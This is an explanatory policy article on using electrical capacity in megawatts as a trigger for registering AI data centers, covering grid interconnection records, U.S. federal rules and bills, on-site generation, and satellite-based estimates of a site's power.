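# Electrical power capacity as a trigger for registering AI data centers

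## What it means to register a data center by its electrical capacity

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A government that requires registration makes the operator tell an authority who owns the facility, where it is and what it holds, and update the record when those facts change. Unlike a license, registration does not make the operator wait for approval. A power trigger is a rule that imposes a duty like this once a facility's electrical capacity reaches a set number of megawatts.

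The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, describes public information on data centers as often incomplete or opaque, despite the press attention they receive. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, writes that American operators largely choose what to disclose about their electricity use because there are no standard federal or state reporting rules.

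A register needs a size trigger because small data centers are so common. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. The second range is probably an undercount, but a 10-megawatt trigger would still leave authorities worldwide with hundreds of sites to register, or perhaps a thousand or two, rather than tens of thousands. In February 2026, a British minister defended the thresholds in the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* as a way to cover the sites whose disruption would do the most harm while sparing smaller operators the burden (Hansard, 2026).

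Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would require filings from any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, except those that the federal government runs solely for itself. At least 180 days before opening, the operator would send the state or two federal agencies estimates of the site's first-year electricity and water use, along with details of its backup power. It would then file annual reports. Failing to file could cost an operator up to $50,000 a day if the failure was negligent and up to $100,000 a day if it was knowing. The long list of required facts includes the fuel stored for backup generators but not the number or type of chips.

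### Megawatts, chips and computing speed

A megawatt (MW) is one million watts and measures the rate at which a site uses electricity. Megawatt-hours measure the energy used over time, so a site that draws a steady 10 MW uses 240 megawatt-hours in a day. The difference matters for a register because a site's plans and its agreement with the utility state its capacity in megawatts before it opens, while its energy use can be measured only after it starts running.

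Power usually reaches a data center over high-voltage lines. A substation lowers the voltage, and switchgear and batteries distribute the supply and protect it from interruptions. The power used by servers, storage and network equipment is the IT load. Most of the rest runs the cooling, and smaller amounts go to lighting or are lost in the wiring and transformers. The total is the facility load. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's energy use divided by the energy use of its IT equipment. At a PUE of 1.3, a site with an IT load of 10 MW needs 13 MW in total.

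A rule therefore has to specify how it counts megawatts. With a trigger at 12 MW, the site in this example would have to register if the rule counted facility load but not if it counted IT load. Warner's bill does not define "power demand". It also lets operators report the electricity they "contracted for or consumed", two quantities that can differ widely, although it separately requires them to report the year's peak demand in megawatts.

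The main equipment of interest in an AI data center is the AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models require. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), and analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". FLOP without the "/s" is a total count of operations, such as all those used to train one model. FLOP/s and FLOP are related in the same way as megawatts, which measure a rate, and megawatt-hours, which measure a total.

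### The argument for a power trigger

The case for using megawatts to find large AI sites rests on three premises and a conclusion.

1. Large-scale AI needs many chips. The United Nations, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), puts the growth in training computation for the most advanced models at roughly a doubling every six months over the past decade. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say that developing such models takes thousands of specialized chips.
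2. Chips need power roughly in proportion to their number. Koopmanschap and Barten reckon that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW and 1,000 draw about 1 MW, or a kilowatt apiece.
3. Power leaves traces that the operator does not control. The utility holds the application for a connection and reads the meter. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which the site has to release somewhere.
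4. So an outsider can check a megawatt limit more easily than a chip count.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes both grid data and infrared imaging as ways to find data centers that a country has not declared. In a domestic case, xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits before its Colossus supercomputer in Tennessee had a full grid connection. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the public learned of this from flights that civil society groups had commissioned. However, grid data could miss on-site generation like this, because its output need not pass through a utility's meter.

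Chips are harder to observe because they sit indoors and can change hands. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Epoch surveyed only large, visible facilities, so a fuller search would locate more. But a register of facilities needs the chips' locations, and ownership data alone doesn't provide them.

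Computing speed has a different problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing thresholds that governments have adopted so far depend on figures that companies report themselves. Definitions based on use are no easier to apply. The tax section of Warner's bill defines an "AI data center" as a facility with at least one graphics processor, of which at least 20 percent is used to develop or operate AI. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), notes that the bill gives no method for calculating the 20 percent. It could refer to floor space, chips, hours or electricity. A threshold in megawatts leaves some room for dispute, but much less than a definition based on use.

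Much of the literature on detecting data centers concerns treaties, where a state may try hard to hide a site. A domestic register is easier to enforce because most operators will comply with a clear duty, so the authority needs independent records mainly to catch omissions. Warner's bill would provide for this by allowing federal agencies and participating states to request information from electric utilities. It would also void any confidentiality agreement that blocked a required disclosure.

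The argument for registering data centers by electrical capacity has three main weaknesses. A site can contract for power that it never draws, so its contracted capacity may overstate how much computing it runs. The total also includes power for cooling and non-AI computing, so a large load does not by itself show that a site runs AI. And chips do more computing per watt each year, so a fixed number of megawatts can support more AI computing over time.

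### Four purposes for one unit

Legislators already set megawatt thresholds, but mostly for reasons unrelated to what AI systems can do. A rule's purpose determines which megawatts count toward the threshold and what the operator has to disclose, so a register that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another.

The most direct use of registering data centers by electrical capacity is grid reliability. Grid operators must keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, and a large load that appears or vanishes suddenly makes this harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation recount that in 2024, 60 data centers in Virginia went offline at once, and grid operators had to take emergency measures to prevent wider outages. S&P Global describes a Senate bill, the POWER Up Act, that would apply federal rules to connecting loads with a projected peak demand of 100 MW or more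 to interstate transmission lines. North American grid regulators also plan to register computational loads of 50 MW or more. Facility load is the right measure for grid reliability because a megawatt used for cooling strains a power line as much as a megawatt used for AI.

Energy reporting serves climate and resource policy. The European Union's revised Energy Efficiency Directive requires it of individual data centers. Reported measures include power usage effectiveness (PUE) and a counterpart for water. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) argues that neither measures efficiency directly and that both can reward operators for building larger sites that use more resources. In the United States, the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, wants states to review every data center project that uses, plans to use or could use 20 MW, including projects that generate their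 own power and never connect to the grid. The institute is concerned with water, emissions, subsidies and jobs as well as electricity. Because its threshold counts power a project could use, it would cover sites that a rule based on metered consumption would miss.

Cybersecurity rules use a site's size as a proxy for how many people and services depend on it. As the law firm Gowling WLG explains in *Regulating data centres*, the British bill measures size by rated IT load, the power that a facility is designed to supply to its computing equipment. The proxy is imperfect because a small data center may run systems that a whole country relies on. Baroness Kidron has tabled an amendment to address this, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would cover any data center, whatever its rated IT load, if the regulator, Ofcom, thought its failure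 likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

AI oversight is concerned with who has enough computing to train or run the most capable systems, and what they are doing with it. Warner's legislative package of July 2026 handles this separately from data centers. Its disclosure bill has a 25 MW threshold and applies whether or not a facility runs AI. A companion bill, as King & Spalding describe it, would create a public registry of frontier models, defined by what they can do, with no threshold for power or computing. Officials would not learn from either bill which building a registered model runs in.

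### Megawatts in proposals for AI oversight

Proposals to control AI by controlling its hardware nearly always measure computing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of these set thresholds, none in megawatts. All four would prohibit training runs above a total number of operations, from 10^24 FLOP in the strictest to 10^27 in the loosest. Two would also cap the speed of a computing cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues would forbid concentrations of chips exceeding 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Five of the eight proposals include monitoring power consumption as one way to find hidden chips.

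American policy took the same approach. The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reporting of large computing clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the requirement applied to clusters with fast networking and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which on H100s would have meant a site of very roughly 100 MW.

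The closest thing to a megawatt trigger for AI oversight is in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. According to Sanders's office, the sponsors want a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. A site would count as an AI data center if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It would also count if its rated capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts and it has either racks that can each receive 20 kilowatts or more, or liquid cooling that reaches individual components.

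The extra conditions in the physical test filter out much of the non-AI computing that a bare 20 MW limit would catch, because racks of ordinary servers mostly draw far less than 20 kilowatts, while racks full of AI accelerators often draw more. An inspector could also apply these conditions without knowing what software a site runs. But the bill would ban construction and require federal reporting, not create a register. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, noise, finances and wages, but would not have to include chips or models. The Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a House version (2026) in June. The Associated Press, in a report that PBS carried in March (2026), judged the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber.

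The investor Albert Wenger comes closer to the idea of registration in a blog post on Continuations, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. He suggests that the United States and China limit the gigawatts (thousands of megawatts) of data centers they add, and treat sites of a gigawatt or more as declared facilities, much as states declare nuclear sites to international inspectors. Chip tracking and on-site inspections would back up the declarations. The post does not define which gigawatts count or explain how they would be declared.

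In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers acquire "last-resort" powers to shut down data centers in an AI emergency. The amendment contains no megawatt figure and uses the definition of a data center from the cybersecurity rules.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no law or fully drafted proposal that would require a data center to register for AI oversight because it had passed a set number of megawatts. One likely reason is that treaty proposals set limits too low to detect from electricity records. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, which would not stand out from the loads of ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even a steady load of 10 MW could equally belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a paper mill.

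## What grid applications and utility records show, and what they miss

A large data center must go through months or years of paperwork before it can draw power from the grid, whereas sixteen chips can run unnoticed in an ordinary building. The paperwork starts with an interconnection request, an application to connect a new load of a stated number of megawatts, and continues after connection with monthly electricity bills.

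Suppose a developer plans a 200 MW data center in Ohio. The local utility owns the wires and deals with the customer. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, plans and runs the high-voltage network that supplies those wires. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates that network's rates and rules, while Ohio's utility commission regulates the sale of electricity to the data center.

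| Step | What goes on record | Who holds it | When | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | Location, megawatts, voltage, target dates, applicant | Utility | Months to years before opening | Usually only the utility and its regulators |
| Study | Whether existing lines suffice; upgrades and their cost | Utility and PJM | Within months of the request | The public can see many upgrades, but often not the customer |
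| Agreement | Contracted capacity, schedule, minimum payments | Utility, sometimes FERC or the state | Before the utility builds the connection | The parties; the public if the utility has to file it |
| Energization | Date of first power, equipment tests, early load | Utility and PJM | At opening | The utility and PJM |
| Metered billing | Energy use and peak draw | Utility | Every month after opening | The utility and the customer |

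### From request to study

Developers in PJM apply to the utility that owns the nearby transmission lines, and each utility sets its own requirements. Delmarva Power, for instance, has proposed an application process for projected loads of 50 MW or more and a separate rate class for customers whose monthly peak reaches 25 MW. PJM's own customer is normally the utility. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), a utility that takes on a new load notifies PJM and amends its existing service agreement. PJM may therefore learn the size and location of a load without learning whose computers will use the power.

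A request for electrical service gives an authority its earliest view of a project, though the warning may be short. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in parts of the central United States, told FERC that large customers often request service only months before they want to open. Requests also don't reliably predict what developers will build, because many are speculative and some developers file the same project with several utilities.

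The utility then studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, it designs upgrades and presents them at PJM's stakeholder meetings, and PJM checks that they won't harm the wider network. PJM's website lists these projects with their cost, status and main cause, such as load growth. FERC observed that the listings don't appear to separate upgrades for large loads from other work, though a careful reader could guess from a new substation at the edge of a town that a data center is coming.

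FERC wants PJM to fix this or explain why it shouldn't. It suggested a searchable page showing the total megawatts of proposed large loads in each pricing zone, the upgrades each service request would require, and their estimated cost. It also suggested that applicants disclose any similar request pending for the same customer. The second idea may be more useful for a register, because PJM would need to know who the customer was to apply it.

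### From agreement to monthly bill

The agreement fixes the site's contracted capacity, the most power the utility has promised to supply. Most such agreements are private, but some are becoming public because of concern about who pays for new power lines. FERC now holds that when a data center guarantees payments toward a utility's transmission costs, the agreement should be on file with the commission. Several utilities, including Commonwealth Edison in Illinois and PECO in Pennsylvania, had already filed such agreements. FERC makes filings public, except for any parts the filer asks to keep confidential.

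FERC also proposed that every large load in PJM be covered by a cost recovery agreement, with a minimum payment based on the megawatts of service requested. Tying the megawatt figure to a financial commitment would make it better evidence of a real project than an application alone.

A data center's load usually climbs slowly after the utility switches on its connection. PJM's transmission owners told FERC that many data centers start far below the demand they eventually reach. A trigger based on measured power could therefore take effect long after the site opens.

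With the right equipment, a grid operator can monitor a running site closely. SPP requires its largest new customers to provide live load data, allow remote disconnection, and raise or lower their load by no more than 20 MW per minute. FERC asked PJM to consider similar rules, along with hourly forecasts and phasor measurement units, which can detect changes too fast for ordinary data systems.

The utility's meter gives the most reliable figure for a data center's power draw, because the utility bills from it. The grid operator PJM charges the utility for transmission based on the utility's total demand at peak times, so those charges don't show how much any one data center draws. A registry would have to ask the utility or the data center's operator for a single building's peak draw.

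### How a registry could get the data

The simplest way to get this information is to ask operators, although they also have the most reason to leave something out. An operator knows its total load, including any power it generates itself, and is usually the only party involved that knows which chips it has installed.

The authority could check operators' answers against utility records. Each utility could send it a list of customers whose contracted capacity exceeds the trigger and update the list with each new agreement. The list would also include steel mills and chemical plants, but an official could quickly remove most of these by name and address. Senator Warner's disclosure bill would let federal agencies and participating states request such information from utilities.

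There are far fewer grid operators to deal with than utilities. FERC regulates six grid operators and Texas has its own, but much of the Southeast and the West has none. Grid operators also rely on utilities for much of their information. In comments to FERC, PJM (2025) argued that any centralized process for connecting large loads must keep utilities involved in the studies because they own and understand the equipment.

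A statistical agency has staff who know how to design a survey and follow up on missing answers. But when a U.S. agency collects data under a pledge to use it only for statistics, it can't pass individual answers to a regulator for enforcement. A registry would need its own legal authority to collect the data, or a law requiring the statistical agency to share or publish it.

### Where the federal large-load rules stand

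On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department sent FERC a proposal for connecting loads of 20 MW or more to the interstate transmission system. According to the law firm White & Case, the department recommended standard deposits for studies, studying new loads together with new power plants, and charging each new load the full cost of the network upgrades it needs.

Instead of starting a national rulemaking, FERC issued six orders on June 18, 2026, one for each grid operator it regulates, telling them to defend their current rules or propose better ones. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders don't themselves change any tariff, the document that sets an operator's rates and rules. Supporters expected the orders to work faster than a national rulemaking. One supporter, former FERC chairman Mark Christie,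 called the Energy Department's version "very flawed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*.

In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak load of at least 50 MW, that connects at more than 69 kilovolts and is not part of a co-location arrangement. (In such an arrangement the load connects on a power plant's side of the plant's link to the grid.) FERC wrote the definition for grid planning, and a registry that borrowed it would inherit several gaps:

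- It covers new customers only, so data centers already running would stay off the list.
- It sets the bar at 50 MW instead of 20. At roughly a kilowatt per H100, a site just under 50 MW could hold almost 50,000 of them.
- It leaves out sites that connect at lower voltages. SPP avoids this by also counting loads of 10 MW or more that connect at 69 kilovolts or below.
- It leaves out co-located data centers, which FERC is handling in a separate case.

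The definition treats a site as a single load even if it has several grid connections. This would help a registry because an operator couldn't avoid the definition by splitting a 90 MW campus between two connections.

FERC based the orders on its authority over transmission service and left retail sales and the siting of data centers to the states. In October 2026, it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan for large loads. Part of that plan would have let PJM cut power to large loads that had no matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reported that FERC said this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. An AI register that existed only as a condition of grid service could face the same objection. A register created by Congress would have a firmer legal basis.

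All six grid operators answered the June orders between November 13 and 19, according to an investor newsletter, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible loads, customers who bring their own generating capacity, and clearer costs, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) covers five of the filings.

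PJM's proposal would probably give PJM an earlier and fuller view of new loads than utilities give it today. But Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the proposal would slow both new power plants and new customer connections. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, sent FERC a separate proposal on computational loads in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

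### Federal surveys and disclosure bills

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, has tried several times to measure data centers' electricity use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, EIA approached 50 facilities in an early voluntary pilot and received nine responses.

In 2024 EIA tried to make reporting mandatory, starting with cryptocurrency mines. It identified 137 of them in the United States and tallied 10,275 MW of maximum demand at the mines for which it had figures. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. A load of 10,275 MW running continuously would use about 90 million megawatt-hours a year, close to the top of that range. EIA could find many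 large sites without the operators' help, but it couldn't tell how close to maximum demand they were running.

EIA used emergency authority to launch a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners, but halted it after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, Kearney reported for Reuters. When EIA tried again, some of the miners' advocates said a survey should cover all data centers instead of singling out cryptocurrency, according to Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage*.

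In March 2026, EIA launched three pilots to collect data on data centers in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each for data on at least one data center in the region, including its energy sources, electricity consumption, servers and cooling. Even if every company responded, the result would therefore not be a census. Companies can also decline. EIA (2026) explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the government clearance it used for the pilots requires responses to be voluntary.

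A second round of EIA's pilots, due to finish by late September, was to add at least three states. The pilots also collect data on behind-the-meter generation, power that a site produces on its own side of the utility's meter, according to Energy Central's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*. EIA aims to conduct a mandatory national survey, which TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) describes as the agency's first for data centers.

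Congress could speed this up. On October 29, 2026, Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the Data Center Oversight Act, which would require EIA to collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers. Operators would have to disclose who owns each site, how much energy and water it uses, what costs other utility customers might bear, and whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power* (Edwards, 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading information, ten times the maximum in Warner's bill.

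Of the bills now in Congress, Vindman's comes closest to a public national register of data centers. It covers proposed sites, which is especially useful because it would give notice before a site could run anything. However, the disclosures that Edwards lists don't include chips or what the computers do, so an AI authority would learn little more than which addresses to investigate.

Two other bills are narrower. One, from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The other, from Representative Debbie Dingell, would create a federal permit for data centers and make their projected resource demand public, Edwards reported in December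 in *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (2026).

### The confidentiality objection

Operators treat most data on their energy use as proprietary for commercial reasons. A competitor who knew a site's contracted capacity and connection date could estimate how much computing the company was about to add, and a landowner could raise the price of the next plot. A public list of large sites and their backup power might also help someone attack them.

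These are decent arguments against publishing everything, but they are much weaker against reporting to an authority that keeps the details confidential. EIA already requires power plants to answer its surveys, and utilities already hold the contracts and meter readings. FERC took a middle position in its order to PJM, asking for public totals by zone and telling PJM to look for ways to ease confidentiality concerns while still providing the information. But if a zone has only one proposed data center, publishing the zone's total discloses that data center's capacity.

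Some information about large connections should probably be public, because other customers can end up paying for them. Ohio's consumer advocate told FERC that consumers and state regulators have a right to know who is requesting these connections and how the costs could reach consumers' bills. An AI register could publish each site's owner, location and size band, and keep exact loads and equipment lists confidential, without resolving that dispute over disclosure.

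### Power that never crosses the utility's meter

On-site generation is a harder problem than secrecy, because a utility can't hand over data that it doesn't have.

A fully self-supplied data center has its own power plant and no grid connection, so it files no interconnection request and receives no electricity bill. Its plant can also be missing from EIA's annual inventory of generators, which covers plants of 1 MW or more that connect to the grid.

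A partly self-supplied site appears in grid records, but often at a fraction of its actual load. In an example from Mondaq, a 1,000 MW load beside 900 MW of generation buys only 100 MW of firm grid service. A registry based only on contracted grid capacity would underestimate that site by a factor of ten.

Netting can have a similar effect. Under rules that PJM adopted in 2004, a customer may subtract the output of a generator behind its meter from its load. If a data center uses 100 MW and its own generator produces 70 MW, it counts as a 30 MW load. A 50 MW trigger based on the net figure would miss it, even though it runs as many computers as any other 100 MW site with the same overhead.

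The missing 70 MW also matters to the grid. PJM doesn't buy reserves for netted load or plan for it, but must still serve the site if the generator fails, according to Stanisz's 2026 presentation, *Overview of Considerations for PJM’s Anticipated Behind the Meter Generation Compliance*. Data Center Frontier's *PJM Moves to Redefine Behind-the-Meter Power for AI Data Centers* reports that PJM has also warned it may not be able to see some of these arrangements.

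If the site's generators failed and its computers kept running on grid power, its grid draw would briefly jump from 30 MW to 100 MW. That jump would appear in the site's annual peak, so a registry should ask for the peak as well as the average. But the peak would not show the site's full demand if the site switched to batteries and diesel generators, or had controls that stopped it from drawing more than its contracted amount.

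In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to limit how much load a customer can net at one location. PJM considered several thresholds, from 10 MW to the 200 MW that industrial customers wanted, and in February 2026 it proposed 50 MW. The proposal included a three-year transition, protected existing contracts and did not count backup generators. Manufacturers objected that tighter rules could make their combined heat and power plants uneconomic. In June, FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) accepted PJM's filing in part, rejected it in part and directed PJM to file again.

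Published accounts differ on what the 50 MW threshold would apply to. Utility Dive reported that new loads larger than 50 MW would lose netting, whereas the consultancy Customized Energy Solutions describes a limit on the generator's rated capacity. A 100 MW data center with a 45 MW generator would count as 100 MW under the first reading and as 55 MW under the second. A power trigger could avoid the problem by counting a site's total load from every source, regardless of the grid operator's billing rules.

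### Air permits, gas pipes and the Memphis site

A power plant behind the meter appears in other agencies' records. Gas turbines generally need an air permit from a state or local regulator, and the application lists the number and size of the proposed turbines. Diesel backup generators usually need permits too, so even a data center that takes all its power from the grid tends to have a file at the environmental agency. The generators' combined rated output gives a rough upper estimate of the site's load, since operators usually install more backup than they need.

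A gas plant's fuel supply is harder to hide than its paperwork. A 200 MW plant running around the clock at 35% efficiency burns about 45 million cubic feet of gas a day, which requires a substantial pipeline connection. Interstate pipeline companies must post the volumes they schedule at their delivery points. But if the gas comes through a local distribution company, that company's customer records are normally as private as an electric utility's.

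A co-located site can also appear in the power plant's own records. For example, expanding the arrangement between Amazon's data center and the neighboring Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania required PJM to amend the plant's interconnection agreement and file the change with FERC, which made the proposed increase from 300 MW to 480 MW public. FERC rejected the amendment in 2024. Data Center Frontier reports that it cited concerns about reliability and costs to other customers. PJM's chief operating officer testified that year that PJM's load forecasts effectively leave out data centers connected in this way.

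xAI's Colossus site in Memphis shows how far the different records can diverge. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that supplies the city's power, requires its board to approve very large loads, and in November 2024 the board approved 150 MW for xAI. Colossus was already running by then, partly on gas turbines. xAI applied for an air permit in January 2025, and that July the Shelby County Health Department approved 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW. County officials had taken the view that temporary turbines needed no permit during their first year. For that period, anyone who relied on air permits would have found no turbines at the site at all.

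The grid contract and the turbine permit each covered only one of Colossus's power sources, so neither figure gives the site's load. Their sum, 397 MW, is the possible supply, some of which might serve only as backup. A 50 MW trigger would have applied to Colossus on the basis of either record, but only after the computers were running. A requirement that the operator declare its planned load from all sources, including temporary turbines, would have applied before they started.

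## What satellites and heat reveal about a data center's power

A site that generates its own electricity can stay out of a utility's records, but it still has to release heat. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, which must be removed to protect the equipment, so a site drawing 10 MW releases about 10 MW of heat for as long as it runs. A site that burns gas for its power releases even more. At 35% efficiency, a plant supplying 10 MW of electricity uses about 29 MW of fuel, and practically all of that energy ends up as heat at the site.

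Outsiders can use infrared sensors to measure the warmth of a data center's roofs, fans and pavement, which can show whether the site is running. Ordinary satellite images show cooling towers, chillers, substations and transmission lines, which indicate how much power the designers planned for. Published work has made much more progress with ordinary images than with infrared.

### What ordinary images show

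Most large data centers have cooling equipment outdoors, where it can release heat into the air. Air-cooled chillers blow air over coils of hot refrigerant, while cooling towers let some of the cooling water evaporate. From above, an air-cooled chiller looks like a long box with a grid of small fans, and a cooling tower looks like a block with a few much larger ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst can identify most features of a large site at a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel, but can generally make out the individual fans on a chiller only in images sharper than 30 centimeters per pixel.

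Substations are fairly easy to recognize too. In the United States they are usually open gray lots with transformers, steel frames and cables, but in China and the United Arab Emirates they may be indoors. Backup generators look like rows of plain boxes without fans. A warehouse can be as big and flat-roofed as a data hall, but it has trucks and loading bays around it instead of this equipment.

Analysts can roughly estimate a site's power capacity in megawatts from the size of its substations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published the location of a planned 150 MW substation. Later images showed a second substation of about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 MW of capacity, which matched the utility's announcements. The inference depended on the utility having published the first substation's capacity.

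Satellite images can also help check companies' claims about construction. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an authority that spotted a site when the land was being cleared would probably have time to contact the owner before any chips were running.

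Searching for unknown sites is harder. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, photographing the contiguous United States (nearly 8 million square kilometers) once would cost over $100 million. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free images, but their 10-meter pixels show only cleared land and new buildings, not fans.

Analysts therefore tend to start from a lead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers read that Amazon had data centers there, so they searched images of the county for recently cleared land. They recognized the new buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. A registry with access to utilities' customer lists would have much better leads than news reports.

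### How Epoch AI estimates megawatts

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates the power from the cooling equipment:

1. Analysts identify the type of equipment in a high-resolution image and count the units and their fans.
2. A statistical model estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Epoch AI based the model on specifications for hundreds of cooling products.
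3. Multiplying the capacity of one unit by the number of units gives the total cooling capacity.
4. Dividing that total by a "cooling overhead" gives the IT load. The division is necessary because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.
5. Multiplying the IT load by the peak PUE gives the facility load. Peak PUE compares power capacities instead of energy use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

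One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. Epoch AI can check this against a permit that lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts, so the towers can remove about 212 MW of heat.

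The cooling capacity should lie between the IT load and the facility load. With a peak PUE of 1.2, a cooling capacity of 210 MW therefore implies an IT load between 175 and 210 MW for the building. Epoch AI's database entry *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power as of September 2026.

Applications for air permits provide a further check, since they often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings as well as the capacity of the backup generators. However, Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than a site's peak load, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. A permit can therefore understate the load of the sites that are most important for an AI register to include.

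When a company discloses its number of chips, Epoch AI multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other IT equipment. It trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but usually lacks the data for it. For the Stargate site that OpenAI and Oracle are developing in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave facility loads between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

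### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the true cooling capacity was available. In other cases, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. These comparisons make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it on the reference data. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value.

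That range matters a lot for sites near a registration trigger of 50 MW of IT load. A site estimated at 50 MW could easily have anything from 36 to 70 MW. An official could confidently write to the owner of a site estimated at 100 MW, but would want a contract or a design document before accusing the owner of a site estimated at 55 MW of failing to register.

The estimates can be far off if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once applied its cooling tower model to a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data center can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

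Even a correct count gives only the site's capacity, not its actual power use. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning. For Colossus, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, the federation reports estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW based on Epoch AI's method, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This is well above the 15% of chips in the older figures that Koopmanschap and Barten used, although the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Epoch AI says that data centers below 100 MW could together provide significant AI computing capacity. Many of them would still exceed a 25 or 50 MW trigger.

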